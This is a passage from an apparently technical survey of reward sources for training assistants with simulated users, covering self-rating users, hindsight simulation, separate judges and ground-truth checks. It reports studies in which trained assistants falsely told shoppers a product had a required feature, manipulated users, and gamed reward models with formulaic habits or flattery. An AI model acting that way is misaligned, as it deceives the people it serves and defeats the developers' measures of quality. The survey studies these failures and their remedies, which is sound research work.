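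| Simulated user in training | Source of reward | Computation (10¹⁹ operations) | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained assistant) | None | None | 28.8% |
| Prompted | Separate judge | 5.26 | 39.8% |
| Prompted | Its own rating | 2.10 | 40.5% |
| Trained on messages only | Separate judge | 5.29 | 40.6% |
| Trained with hidden evaluations | Separate judge | 5.48 | 41.1% |
| Trained with hidden evaluations | Its own rating | 2.45 | 41.4% |

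When the simulated user was fully trained, using its own ratings as the reward produced an assistant that scored 0.4 points higher than using the judge's, but this difference is within the noise. Each assistant took the test three times, and the standard deviations of their scores were 0.6 and 1.0 points. Those figures leave out the variation between training runs, so the true uncertainty is larger.

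The 55% saving in computation is much larger than the noise, but much of it comes from the judge's size. If the computation needed for judging is proportional to the number of parameters, a 4-billion-parameter judge would reduce the total to about 3.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, and using the simulated user's own rating instead would save only about a quarter of that.

A small judge might not work as well, however. The assistants met 32.5% to 34.8% of the requirements with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, compared with 40.5% when the prompted 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 user gave the ratings. It may be easier to rate a conversation while playing the user, or Gemma 3 may be a better rater than the older Qwen model. Testing the same Gemma model as a separate judge would have distinguished between these explanations.

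More accurate ratings also made little difference to the assistant. Training raised the 4-billion-parameter simulated user's correlation with human ratings from 0.24 to 0.38, but the assistant trained on the better ratings met only 0.9 percentage points more of the requirements. One possible reason is that the correlation is measured across conversations about different tasks, while GRPO compares conversations that start from the same request. Suppose a rater gives 4 to every reply to an easy request and 2 to every reply to a hard one. If people also rate replies to easy requests higher, its ratings will correlate with theirs, but every advantage in GRPO will be zero.

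*UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports a test closer to what GRPO needs, using 800 pairs of replies to the same message. The pairs came from the logs of a Chinese assistant, where the user's behaviour showed which reply they preferred. Prompted language models picked that reply in 55% to 65% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and 83% for human annotators. A model trained on users' choices reached 77% when it compared the two replies directly. Another model trained on the same choices, but built to score each reply separately, reached 60%, and one trained on likes and dislikes of single replies reached 53%. A simulated user that rates its own conversation has the same disadvantage as a model that scores replies separately, because it never sees the alternative.

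Naous and colleagues did not test whether their assistant learned to exploit the ratings. The checklists show that its replies became more useful, but they would not necessarily reveal flattery or false claims. The evaluation also covered single replies, although the assistant was trained for conversations. Gemini both graded the checklists and wrote the ratings from which the simulated user learned, so the assistant might have scored well because it had picked up Gemini's preferences. The experiment's small scale is little reassurance, because Williams and colleagues found manipulation in models of similar size after one or two turns.

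### Rating after the outcome

Making a simulated user rate more like a real one does not help when the assistant would fool the real user too. Liang and colleagues therefore developed Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), in which the simulated user acts on the assistant's advice and sees the result before it gives feedback.

Most of the RLHS experiments take place in a simulated shop. The customer, played by Llama-3.1-70B, chooses between three versions of a product and needs one particular feature. The assistant has a list of prices and features, some of them marked "not specified", and the customer has to ask about them. In one conversation, the customer needs a television with 8K resolution and would like the cheapest one. Option A has 8K and costs $1,860, option B costs $1,010 with no resolution specified, and option C has 8K and costs $1,438. An assistant trained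 on immediate feedback says that B has 8K, so the customer buys it, while an assistant trained with RLHS recommends C.

Liang and colleagues score the customer's decision with a measure they call true utility. It is −1 if the customer buys a product that lacks the required feature and 0 if the customer buys nothing. Otherwise, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. If B turns out not to have 8K, buying C scores 1, buying A scores 1,438 / 1,860 = 0.77, and buying B scores −1.

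#### Foresight and hindsight

A customer who gives feedback at the end of the conversation has to predict how the purchase will turn out. Let s be the relevant facts about the world, such as whether B has 8K, and let z be the customer's state of mind after the conversation. EU(s, z) is the utility to expect if the facts are s and the customer acts on z. Liang and colleagues distinguish two averages of it:

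foresight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from the customer's beliefs

hindsight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from a separate model of the world

The customer's state of mind affects the decision in both the foresight and hindsight values, but it affects the predicted outcome only in the foresight value. Suppose B does not have 8K, but the assistant has made the customer 95% sure that it does. The foresight value of buying B is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90. If an honest assistant instead rules out B and makes the customer 95% sure that C has 8K, the foresight value of buying C is also 0.90, so immediate feedback does not reward the honest recommendation any more than the dishonest one. If the world model correctly records that C has 8K and B does not, the hindsight values are −1 for B and 1 for C. This works only if the world model does not rely on the assistant's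 claims.

They also prove a limit on how much a rater can misjudge the difference between two policies by watching only the first N steps after a conversation. If rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and each further step counts γ times as much as the one before, the error is at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the error is at most 1.1 for N = 20 and less than 0.05 for N = 50. The largest possible difference is 10. The proof assumes that the rater sees the real consequences. It does not establish how well a language model would simulate them.

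#### Results in the simulated shop

In training, the simulated customer visits two shops with different assistants, decides what to buy in each, and says which service was better. With immediate feedback, it makes this comparison right after deciding. In partial hindsight, the main version of RLHS, it first learns whether what it bought has the required feature. Each method used 10,000 of these comparisons. Liang and colleagues used them either to build a reward model for PPO or to train the assistant with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which needs no reward model.

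With PPO and immediate feedback, the average satisfaction of customers served by Llama-2-7B rose to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. Since no purchase can score below −1, at least 71% of these customers must have bought a product that lacked what they needed. With partial hindsight, true utility was 0.18. DPO gave similar results, with true utility of −0.51 under immediate feedback and 0.18 under partial hindsight.

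A less capable world model also worked. True utility after PPO was 0.12 when Llama-2-7B itself simulated the outcomes instead of the 70-billion-parameter model. This supports the argument that inaccurate outcomes do less harm than outcomes the assistant can influence. But the outcomes are easy to simulate here because every product in the shop has a fixed list of features. The results of advice about a career or an illness would be much harder to predict.

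The effects extended beyond shopping. On a test of whether models can recognise invented answers to questions, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 57% to 50% after training on immediate feedback in the shopping task, but was 58% after RLHS.

#### What the customer still doesn't learn

Partial hindsight covers only the product the customer bought. In another conversation, a customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A ($950) and option B ($770) both have them. The assistant trained with partial hindsight says that only A meets the requirement, so the customer buys it and then learns that it does have adjustable racks. The customer has paid $180 more than necessary but sees no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues present this as a failure of the method. They also trained assistants with oracle hindsight, which gives the customer full information about every option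 and would reveal that B has adjustable racks too.

Under partial hindsight, a customer who doesn't buy anything learns nothing further. An assistant could therefore avoid bad feedback by talking customers out of purchases that would have suited them, much as Williams and colleagues' booking agent learned to discourage bookings. Liang and colleagues do not report this behaviour, but their feedback would not clearly penalise it.

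#### The study with people

In the 200-person study described earlier, people rated the two assistants almost equally until they learned how their purchases had turned out. But true utility averaged −0.16 for people advised by the assistant trained on immediate feedback and 0.43 for those advised by the RLHS assistant. People's immediate ratings correlated significantly with true utility for the RLHS assistant, but not for the other assistant (p = 0.47). Training on immediate approval seems to have made that approval a worse guide to the quality of the advice.

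The simulated customer agreed well with people, yet training on its immediate feedback produced an assistant that misled people, so the problem was not that it rated differently from them. In a separate study, Liang and colleagues had 30 people compare the two shops in each of ten scenarios. The simulated customer preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten, and its purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time. However, ten scenarios are too few to establish near-perfect agreement, and each customer had a single clear requirement.

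### How closely simulated ratings match people's

Agreement is usually lower when the user has more to judge than one product feature. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compared people's and language models' answers to the same questionnaire about the same customer-service conversations. It put every answer on a scale from 0 to 1 and scored agreement by the average distance between the model's answers and people's, with 100 meaning identical answers. Different groups of people scored 97.4 against each other, while the language models scored between about 62 and 78. A typical score of 74 means that answers differ on average by about a quarter of the scale, or one point on a five-point question.

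Claude 3 Haiku scored highest on rating in the main comparison (78.3), even though its conversational style was the least like people's. Four models that other researchers had fine-tuned to imitate people scored between 61.6 and 72.8, no better than general-purpose models given instructions. A developer using a coupled design therefore cannot assume that a simulated user with a humanlike conversational style will also give humanlike ratings.

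This measure overstates the problem for training in one respect, because it counts uniform leniency as an error, and GRPO cancels that out. GPT-5.1 rated the agent too high overall by 18% of the scale, or about 0.7 points out of 5. However, the study does not report whether the models ranked alternative conversations on the same task in the same order as people did.

Some judgments seem hard for a language model to predict even with a lot of information about the person. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested this with researchers who used an assistant that writes personalised research reports. Four language models received the same material the users had seen and tried to predict which parts the users disliked. None did better than always guessing the more common answer. The test was deliberately difficult because it matched each disliked output with a liked one in a similar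 style.

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), a study from Amazon, found much closer agreement. Three people rated 150 conversations from τ²-Bench without knowing whether the task had succeeded. Their satisfaction ratings correlated at 0.85 with Claude Opus 4.8's and 0.83 with GPT-5.5's, about as high as the agreement between the people themselves. These models are far larger than the ones Naous and colleagues trained. The task may also have been easier, because the people, like the models, were reading someone else's conversation. Someone who has spent half an hour on their own document may have reasons for their rating that are not in the transcript.

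Even with this level of agreement, satisfaction was not a good measure of success. Of the 40 conversations that the three people found satisfying, 23 had failed the customer's task. That is 57.5%, close to the failure rate in the whole sample (57.3%), so satisfaction did not predict whether the task had succeeded. Their ratings of clarity, respect and helpfulness did not predict it either. The human ratings in *SimulatorArena*, which Naous and colleagues used as their standard, have the same problem. Bodhwani and colleagues found that 12 of 31 mathematics conversations that people rated at least 8 out of 10 had ended with an incorrect answer.

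A simulated user that reproduced these ratings perfectly would still reward many failures. Bodhwani and colleagues got better results by giving the same language models the customer's goal and the agent's tool calls, and asking first whether the agent had followed the rules and solved the problem. In a larger set of conversations, 40.2% had failed. The failure rate was 32.7% among those the models rated as satisfying from the dialogue alone, and 20.0% among those they approved with the additional information. The instructions and the information changed together, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

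## Reward from a separate judge model

If a second model does the scoring, the simulated user only has to behave like a person. The developer can also show the scorer things no customer would know, such as the agent's tool calls, without making the simulated user behave unrealistically.

Suh and colleagues use a simple version of this design. The simulated user receives a short summary of what a real person wanted from ChatGPT and talks to the policy for up to five turns. Two judges, Qwen3-32B and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, then each score the whole conversation from 0 to 10. The reward is the average score.

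### One reply or the whole conversation

A judge can also score each reply separately, but the value of a reply often depends on what follows. Suppose a user asks for a blog post about learning a language, and the policy asks who will read it. That reply contains no blog post, so a judge that sees only that reply may rate it below a generic draft, even if the user's answer would lead to a much better post. Scoring the finished conversation avoids this problem but gives every reply the same credit.

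*CollabLLM* (2025) scores a reply by simulating how the conversation would continue. From some point in a conversation, the policy writes a candidate reply. The simulated user answers it, the policy responds, and the two carry on to the end. A reward function R then scores the full conversation against the user's goal, g. The continuation is partly random, so the reward for the reply is an average over possible continuations:

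reward of a reply = average of R(conversation so far + continuation | g)

Other candidate replies from the same point get scores the same way. If three continuations of the generic draft score 5, 6 and 4, and three continuations of the question score 8, 9 and 7, the draft gets a score of 5 and the question gets 8. Fine-tuning then teaches the policy to prefer replies that lead to better conversations.

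Comparing two replies this way takes six simulated continuations, and the result depends on how the simulated user behaves in them. Suh and colleagues reuse the role-play instructions from *CollabLLM*, which tell the simulated user to make vague requests at first and let the assistant ask for clarification. A clarifying question will therefore usually get a helpful answer in simulation, whereas a real user might reply "just write it". The policy could learn to ask too many questions even if the judge scores every simulated conversation correctly.

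### Written criteria or learned preferences

The judges used by Suh and colleagues follow a written rubric to assess whether the policy addressed what the user wanted and whether the response was useful and clear. A developer can read and change such a rubric. However, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* that a rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include.

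The alternative is a reward model that learns from people's choices between two replies to the same message. It gives each reply a score r, and training adjusts the scores so that

P(people prefer reply A to reply B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is again the logistic function. A reply that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of the time. Baldo and colleagues, most of whom work at the health company Sword Health, used a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences between counselling replies. Such a model can pick up qualities that the psychologists could not define. They cite research in which psychiatrists agreed poorly when rating language models' responses, even with a shared rubric. But the model gives a number without a reason, so a developer can't easily see which features of a reply raise it.

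### What the judge sees

Suh and colleagues give the judges a summary of the user's goal but hide it from the policy, so the policy earns more reward by finding out what the user wants. This works well when the user wants a concise text. But if the user wants to hear that they did nothing wrong, the same design would have the judge reward validation. Hiding the goal from the judge as well does not solve this. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, a judge that could not see the goal still rewarded much of the same behaviour, probably by reading the users' reactions.

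A developer can limit the judge's access to those reactions. In multi-turn training, Baldo and colleagues have the reward model score each reply using only the conversation up to that point. The user's thanks therefore cannot raise the score of the reply that prompted them, but they are part of the history used to score the next one.

None of these studies involves tools. A judge scoring a policy that books flights would also need the tool log, as the earlier booking example showed.

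### The same judges with different simulated users

In the experiment described earlier, Suh and colleagues changed only the simulated user, which either role-played from instructions or had been fine-tuned on people's messages. The policy was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. For comparison, they also trained an assistant without a simulated user. It wrote single replies within recorded human conversations, and the same judges scored them.

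They then tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 requests from real conversations. Three language models that had not supplied the reward checked each reply against a list of about 11 requirements. In the study with 283 people, each participant wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with two anonymous assistants side by side. Participants chose the better reply at every turn, for at least five turns, and the conversation continued from there. At least 90 people compared each pair of assistants.

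| Training | Judges' score with role-playing user | Judges' score with new fine-tuned user | WildBench requirements met | Preferred by people to untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 61.1 | 51.1% | – |
| Role-playing user | 88.5 | 73.0 | 53.6% | 50.6% |
| Fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.8 | 61.5% | 58.1% |
| Single replies, no simulated user | 87.8 | 80.9 | 61.0% | Not tested |

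Of the two assistants trained with simulated users, people preferred the one trained with the fine-tuned user in 57.3% of direct comparisons (95% confidence interval 53.4% to 61.1%). The judges scored the two almost equally in conversations with the role-playing user, but almost ten points apart in conversations with the new fine-tuned user. So the judges could detect the difference, but it barely showed in conversations with the role-playing user.

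The experiment shows that the choice of simulated user can determine whether a judge's reward produces an assistant that people prefer. It doesn't compare different judges or test the simulated user's own ratings as reward, so it cannot show that a separate judge is the better source of reward. The study with people was also limited to writing, where the choice of simulated user seems to matter most. On WildBench, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements for creative writing than the one trained with the role-playing user, but there was no significant difference in mathematics or coding.

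The last row of the table suggests that whole conversations don't always give a better training signal than single replies. On WildBench, the assistant trained on single replies beat every assistant trained with a role-playing user and matched the one trained with the fine-tuned user. WildBench favours this assistant because the test also asks for one reply to a recorded conversation. In full conversations with the new fine-tuned user, it scored 1.9 points lower than the assistant trained with a fine-tuned user, but well above the one trained with basic role-play.

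Even with an accurate judge, GRPO can discourage the better replies if the simulated users within a group differ, because a good conversation with an impatient user might score lower than a mediocre one with an easy-going user. When Suh and colleagues gave the users personas, they therefore used the same persona for all five conversations in a group.

### A policy that games a separate reward model

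Baldo and colleagues first trained a counselling policy, based on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, to write single replies to recorded conversations. The only reward was the score from the psychologists' reward model, and that score kept rising. They also tested the policy on MindEval, in which one language model plays a patient for ten turns and another rates the counsellor from 1 to 6. The MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and then fell, averaging 3.39 over the last quarter of training. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. In a parallel experiment with short stories and a different reward model, almost every story came to include the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

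Multi-turn training produced much the same result, even though the reward model could see the policy's earlier replies and so could penalise repetition. DeepSeek 4.1 Flash played the patient, the policy wrote up to four replies, and the reward was their average score. MindEval scores rose and then fell while the reward model's score continued to rise.

The policy's habits included asking two or more questions at once, making patients choose between two interpretations of their own feelings, praising ordinary remarks as "perfect" or "powerful", and adding formulaic closing questions. Some of these habits had also appeared in single-reply training, where there was no simulated user to influence. Those habits must come at least partly from flaws in the reward model, which separating the two roles does not remove.

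#### Penalties that change during training

Their remedy, called Dynalize, adds penalties for such habits as they appear. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent replies or conversations, along with their scores. It looks for flaws in the ones that training is reinforcing and may write one new penalty, such as "asks two or more distinct questions in a single turn". The flaw must appear in responses to at least two different starting conversations, and another check rejects penalties that duplicate existing ones. A smaller model then checks everything the policy writes against the current list, and

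reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled responses trigger it any more.

Suppose four replies score 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, and the first triggers two penalties that reduce its reward to 0.2. It goes from 0.3 above the group's average to 0.45 below the new average, so training discourages the reply instead of encouraging it. In multi-turn training, each penalty counts only once per conversation, so a policy that has stacked questions in its first reply gets no further penalty for doing it again in the next three.

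In single-reply training, the penalties raised the best MindEval score from 3.69 to 3.92 and the average over the last quarter from 3.39 to 3.84. The largest improvement was in natural, unformulaic communication, from 2.52 to 3.66. Replies averaged more than four of the listed habits when the policy was trained without penalties, and fewer than two when it was trained with them. In multi-turn training, the penalties also prevented the late decline in MindEval scores.

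The main MindEval judge was GLM 5.2, the same model that wrote the penalties, so it might have favoured replies that avoided them. Baldo and colleagues therefore had two other models rate the same conversations from single-reply training, and their ratings showed gains of 0.46 and 0.64 points in the last quarter. A quirk of GLM 5.2 is thus unlikely to explain the improvement, but the evidence still comes from language models judging conversations with a simulated patient.

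They also tried to fix the reward model by adding about 15,000 pairs in which a high-scoring reply without the listed habits was preferred to one that had them. This increased the training data by half. The new model matched the human preferences in its test set 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.5% before. A policy trained on it still exploited it, mostly through different habits, though stacked questions reappeared.

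Dynalize assumes that new habits will replace old ones, the whack-a-mole problem Carroll described with veto models. It is less suited to harm that affects few users. If 2% of conversations involve a vulnerable user, a sample from 16 starting conversations has only about a 4% chance of including two or more such conversations. A full run has 40 samples, so at least one would probably include two, but the model writing the penalties would have to recognise the pattern from those two cases.

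### Yes-or-no judges that write out their reasoning

Another approach is to build a judge that is harder to game. *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun et al., 2025) trains a companion chatbot with two judge models that write out their reasoning before giving a yes-or-no verdict. One decides whether a reply sounds as if a person wrote it. The other infers what kind of support the user wants and decides whether the chatbot's reply is better than a fixed reference reply of middling quality. Each "yes" earns one point.

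With a yes-or-no reward, a reply that narrowly beats the reference earns the same point as one full of extravagant sympathy, so the policy gains no extra reward by exaggerating once its reply passes. But if the judge wrongly rates extravagant sympathy as good support, the policy can still learn to produce it.

The researchers first prompted leading language models to judge humanlikeness, without training them for the task. The reward kept rising while the policy produced strange text that the judge wrongly rated as humanlike. When asked whether a person or a model had written a reply, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were right only 42% to 51% of the time.

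They then trained two judges of their own. The table shows both judges' accuracy on ordinary replies and on a set of difficult examples, including text that had fooled the earlier judges.

| Trained judge | Ordinary replies | Difficult examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sees only the reply | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| Sees the conversation too | 89.5% | 31.3% |

The first judge had better test results, but training against it led to severe reward hacking. The policy learned to sound natural while ignoring whether its replies made sense in the conversation. *Echo-N1* describes the second judge as the only one usable for training, although it did much worse on the difficult examples. This result and the retrained counselling reward model both show that accuracy on a fixed test is a poor guide to how reliable a judge will be when a policy is trained against it.

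During training, the empathy judge earned a score between 0 and 1 for its reasoning if its verdict was correct, and 0 if the verdict was wrong. When it was rewarded for the verdict alone, its training reward quickly levelled off and its accuracy on new examples then fell.

The finished 32-billion-parameter judge chose the better reply in 93.3% of familiar examples but only 69.0% of examples with replies from an unfamiliar model. A choice counted as correct only if the judge chose the better reply in both orders. The lower figure may matter more for training, because reinforcement learning moves the policy's replies away from those the judge has seen.

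During reinforcement learning, the *Echo-N1* judges scored single replies to fixed conversations. Simulated users helped to generate example conversations for an earlier stage of training and were used again in the final test. The paper criticises SAGE, the basis of RLVER, for having one model both write the user's messages and score the replies. In *Echo-N1*'s own test, the model playing the user is not given the scoring criteria, but a "director" model is given the running score and can instruct the user to become more defensive. The score can therefore still change how the user behaves, even though the user does not set it.

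### Empathy scores and sycophancy

A judge can reward empathy without rating how pleased the user is. In PERM, the policy writes a short analysis of the user's situation and then a reply. A judge scores how well the analysis captures the user's point of view, how warmly and clearly the policy expresses itself, and whether the reply meets the user's unspoken need. The reward uses the harmonic mean of the three scores, which gives more weight to the lowest. Scores of 1, 1 and 0.25 have an arithmetic mean of 0.75 but a harmonic mean of 0.5, so warm language cannot easily make up for missing what the user needs. The same judge also rates the reply as a bystander would, for qualities such as objectivity and accuracy, and this rating adds a smaller amount to the reward.

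In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) used this recipe to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 3,000 single messages, with no simulated user. Its score on a test of counselling replies rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. Its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 35% to 29%, and its score on a test of honesty under pressure fell from 26% to 20%. The bystander score includes accuracy, but the judge had no reference answers to check against.

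Sycophancy did not improve. The policy resisted agreeing with the user on 3.6% of test questions before training and 3.1% after. Since the original model already gave in more than 96% of the time, the test could have shown a large improvement but not a large decline. Judge-scored empathy training might therefore still increase sycophancy in a model that starts out more candid. Shi and colleagues describe the experiment, a single training run, as preliminary.

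### Costs and the view from outside

Judges can use as much hardware as the rest of the training. Each run in Suh and colleagues' experiments took about 600 GPU-hours for roughly 100,000 conversations. Of the eight GPUs, two trained the policy, two ran the simulated user and four ran the judges. A smaller judge would need less hardware, but the 3-billion-parameter judge that Naous and colleagues tried produced much weaker assistants. *Echo-N1* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro could judge empathy fairly well, but only with instructions thousands of tokens long, which made it too slow and expensive to use throughout training.

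A judge also sees the conversation as an outsider and may miss how it felt to the user. Some participants in the writing study preferred the untrained assistant because it was brief, but the rubric covers sufficient information and not brevity. *Echo-N1* argues that human judges have the same problem, because they tend to rate a reply by their own preferences instead of the user's. In that study, the participant in each original conversation checked the model's account of what they had wanted.

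Outsiders may still be good enough at ranking replies, which is what GRPO needs. Shi and colleagues found that people gave quite different empathy ratings to the same reply but generally agreed on which of two replies to the same question was more empathetic. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched people's rankings 78% and 80% of the time. But the human raters were judging replies to someone else's question, so their agreement does not show how the person who asked would have felt.

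A developer could narrow this gap by giving the judge the simulated user's private thoughts, which *CollabLLM*'s role-playing users write before each message. These thoughts would show when a polite "thanks" hid disappointment. But the policy could then raise its reward by improving the simulated user's mood, as in a coupled design.

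## Reward from a ground-truth check

With a ground-truth check, the simulated user only converses, and the reward comes from comparing the outcome with a stored answer. That answer may be a database, a finished product or a single fact, and some designs still need a language model to make the comparison.

### The reward for one τ-bench task

For each τ-bench task, Yao and colleagues store the simulated user's instruction and the correct result, neither of which the policy sees. In one task, the simulated user is Mei Davis, who can either return a water bottle or exchange two other items. The correct result is one change to the database (a return of the bottle, refunded to a particular credit card) and two pieces of text, "54.04" and "41.64", the sums she wants to hear.

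The policy has 15 tools in the shop. Eight leave the database unchanged, and the policy can call them as often as it likes. The other seven change it, and each always has the same effect in the same situation. When the simulated user sends its stop signal, a program computes

reward = database correct (1 or 0) × required text present (1 or 0)

The table applies this formula to several ways the conversation with Davis could end.

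| What the policy does | Database | Text | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes both sums and makes the return | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Makes the return but quotes only one sum | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Quotes both sums but refunds the wrong card | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Quotes both sums and falsely says the return is done | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Quotes both sums and admits that the return failed | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Quotes both sums and makes the return without asking Davis to confirm | 1 | 1 | 1 |

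The last conversation breaks the shop's rules. Yao and colleagues use the same example to explain that a reward of 1 may be necessary for success but is not sufficient.

The check is fair only if each task has exactly one correct final database. If Davis's instruction left the choice of card open, two good conversations could end with different databases, and one would score 0. The researchers therefore ran each retail task more than 40 times with a GPT-4-turbo agent and re-examined the tasks it rarely or never completed.

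*τ²-Bench* has four types of check: the state of the environment, the information the agent gave, the actions it had to take, and statements in ordinary language about what should have happened. Comparing databases would miss a required action such as looking up a ticket before refusing a refund. In the telecom tasks, the simulated user also has tools, so its actions can produce the state that the check requires. Bao and colleagues trained on the retail tasks because the user there cannot complete the task for the policy.

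### A hidden product that the user describes

*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a finished product as the stored answer. In one half of ColBench, its set of collaborative tasks, the policy writes a Python function of up to 50 lines. The policy starts with a general description and the function's name and inputs. The simulated user has the reference code and answers questions about it in words, without writing code. After at most ten exchanges, the policy submits its function, a program runs ten hidden tests, and the reward is 1 only if all ten pass.

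Suppose the function calculates late fees, and the description doesn't say what happens when a payment arrives on the deadline. A policy that asks the user can get the full reward, but one that guesses wrong may get nothing even if it passes nine tests. The reward therefore encourages useful questions without scoring them directly. Even before training, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 22.4% of tasks when it could talk to the user first, compared with 6.9% when it had to answer at once.

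In the other half of ColBench, the policy designs a web page. The simulated user compares the policy's page with a reference page and describes the differences. The reward is the similarity between images of the two pages, as measured by the image model CLIP. Because this score measures visual resemblance, a page with broken links could score as well as one that works. A page better than the reference could also score worse than a close copy.

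A single reward at the end doesn't show which question helped. Zhou and colleagues therefore train a second language model, the critic, which sees the reference product although the policy does not. The critic scores a reply by how much its training has changed the probability of the reply's words:

score = average over the words of log(critic's probability / original model's probability)

Both probabilities depend on the conversation and the reference. The critic learns from pairs of recorded conversations about the same task to give the replies in the more successful conversation a higher total. The second stage needs no new conversations. The policy writes 16 candidate replies for each turn, the critic ranks them, and DPO trains the policy to prefer a reply from the top half to one from the bottom half.

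The trained 8-billion-parameter policy succeeded in 40.4% of programming tasks, the same as GPT-4o. A version trained with DPO on whole conversations reached 34.4%, and one whose critic did not see the reference reached 31.2%. The critic needed training as well as access to the reference. When Zhou and colleagues gave the reference to a prompted judge of the same size, the length and format of replies easily skewed its judgments.

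The simulated user's knowledge is less realistic than the reward. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a real collaborator might have only a general idea of the finished product. A policy could learn to ask questions that only someone looking at the finished code could answer, and it would keep earning reward from the tests because the simulated answers are correct. In the LOGIGEN experiments, too, a policy apparently relied on the habits of one simulated user even though the check was accurate.

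### Eight environments and their checks

In most of UserRL's eight environments, the rule for task completion depends on a language model's verdict, although Qian and colleagues describe task completion as strictly rule-based.

| Environment | The policy's task | What determines the reward |
|---|---|---|
| FunctionGym | Work out a hidden mathematical rule | A program compares the policy's number with the answer |
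| TauGym | Complete τ-bench tasks | τ-bench's own check |
| TravelGym | Learn a traveller's preferences and recommend bookings | A program checks the bookings, and a model decides whether each question concerned a preference |
| IntentionGym | Ask about details missing from a vague request | A model decides which of the listed details each question covers |
| TelepathyGym | Guess what the user is thinking of | A model compares the guess with the answer |
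| TurtleGym | Explain a mysterious story | A model scores the explanation against listed criteria |
| SearchGym | Answer a factual question using web search | By default, a model compares the reply with the answer |
| PersuadeGym | Argue the user out of an opinion | The simulated user reports its own position |

A model that compares a guess with a known answer has less room for error than one that rates a conversation freely. PersuadeGym has no known answer to check against, so it is a coupled design, in which the same model call produces the simulated user's reply and its new position. The user starts at "strongly agree", the first of seven positions, and each step toward "strongly disagree" is worth a sixth of a point. An invented statistic would earn as much as a sound argument if it moved the user equally far.

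Of the two ways of totalling turn rewards described earlier, multiplying each reward by 0.8 for every turn of delay worked better than plain addition. The 8-billion-parameter policy averaged 0.565 with the delay penalty and 0.508 without it. In TravelGym, a relevant question earns 0.2, a successful search 0.2 and the best booking 1. If these happen in that order in the first three turns, the total with the penalty is 1.00. An irrelevant question before them would reduce it to 0.80.

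Training collapsed when each turn was credited only with its own reward. Many useful turns, such as a question that narrows down the possible answers in a guessing game, get no reward of their own. Giving every turn in a conversation equal credit worked best on average.

#### New simulated users, new tasks and people

Qian and colleagues trained policies on five of the environments with Qwen3-32B as the user, then tested them on all eight with GPT-4o as the user. The average score of the 4-billion-parameter policy rose from 0.293 to 0.527, partly because it was first trained to imitate GPT-4o's conversations. The gains therefore held when the user changed. Policies trained with GPT-4o as the user generally scored higher still, but they had the advantage of being tested with the same user.

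The policy improved less on new kinds of task. Nearly half of the test tasks came from TravelGym, where the score rose from 0.14 to 0.51. TelepathyGym and SearchGym were two of the environments kept out of training. The policy correctly guessed five more of the 41 answers in TelepathyGym and correctly answered one more of the 125 questions in SearchGym.

Five doctoral students then took the user's place in TelepathyGym and TurtleGym. The 4-billion-parameter policy guessed 32 of the 41 answers when playing with them and 25 when playing with GPT-4o. The students were told not to reveal the answer, but they gave hints where GPT-4o would say only "yes", "no" or "maybe". One student said that an event had happened in the past, "but not that far". The test shows that people were easier partners in these games, but it doesn't show that training made the policies better with people, because only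 trained policies took part.

### The same reward with less information from the user

Bao and colleagues hid some sentences in the simulated user's replies from the policy but kept the tasks and the final check the same. For example, a customer might ask to return a water bottle, give the order number and request a refund to the original card. The policy would receive the return and refund requests, with a marker for inaudible speech in place of the order number. The simulated user wasn't told which sentences were missing, and its opening message always arrived complete.

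On the booking tasks, as on τ²-Bench, training with incomplete replies did little to improve how policies handled them. In testing with 40% of sentences hidden, a 4-billion-parameter policy trained with complete replies succeeded in 74.6% of conversations, and one trained with 40% of sentences hidden succeeded in 74.8%.

Asking more questions didn't help either. An instruction warning that replies might be incomplete made policies ask five times as often after a gap, but changed success by only −1.2 to +1.9 points. To find out what would help, the researchers copied 150 conversations at points where the policy seemed to have lost a detail it needed, and continued each copy in several ways. Restoring the lost reply raised the average reward by 11.0 points. Asking the user once to repeat it recovered 41% of that gain, but asking at every gap recovered only 12%. Only 105 of the 150 cases turned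 out to be correctly labelled, and in those a single question recovered 25%.

The policy apparently needed to learn which gaps mattered, and a reward at the end of the conversation was a poor way to teach this. A bonus for repairing gaps was also ineffective, and it gave at most 7% of GRPO groups a signal that differed from the task reward.

The method described earlier, which uses the policy's own notes to compare turns from different conversations, was more successful. Its short stage of imitation training does not explain the improvement. With 40% of sentences hidden, a 2-billion-parameter policy trained with this method succeeded in 76.8% of booking tasks, compared with 60.1% for one trained by ordinary GRPO after the same imitation training and with the same kind of notes.

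### Written coaching from the simulated user's reactions

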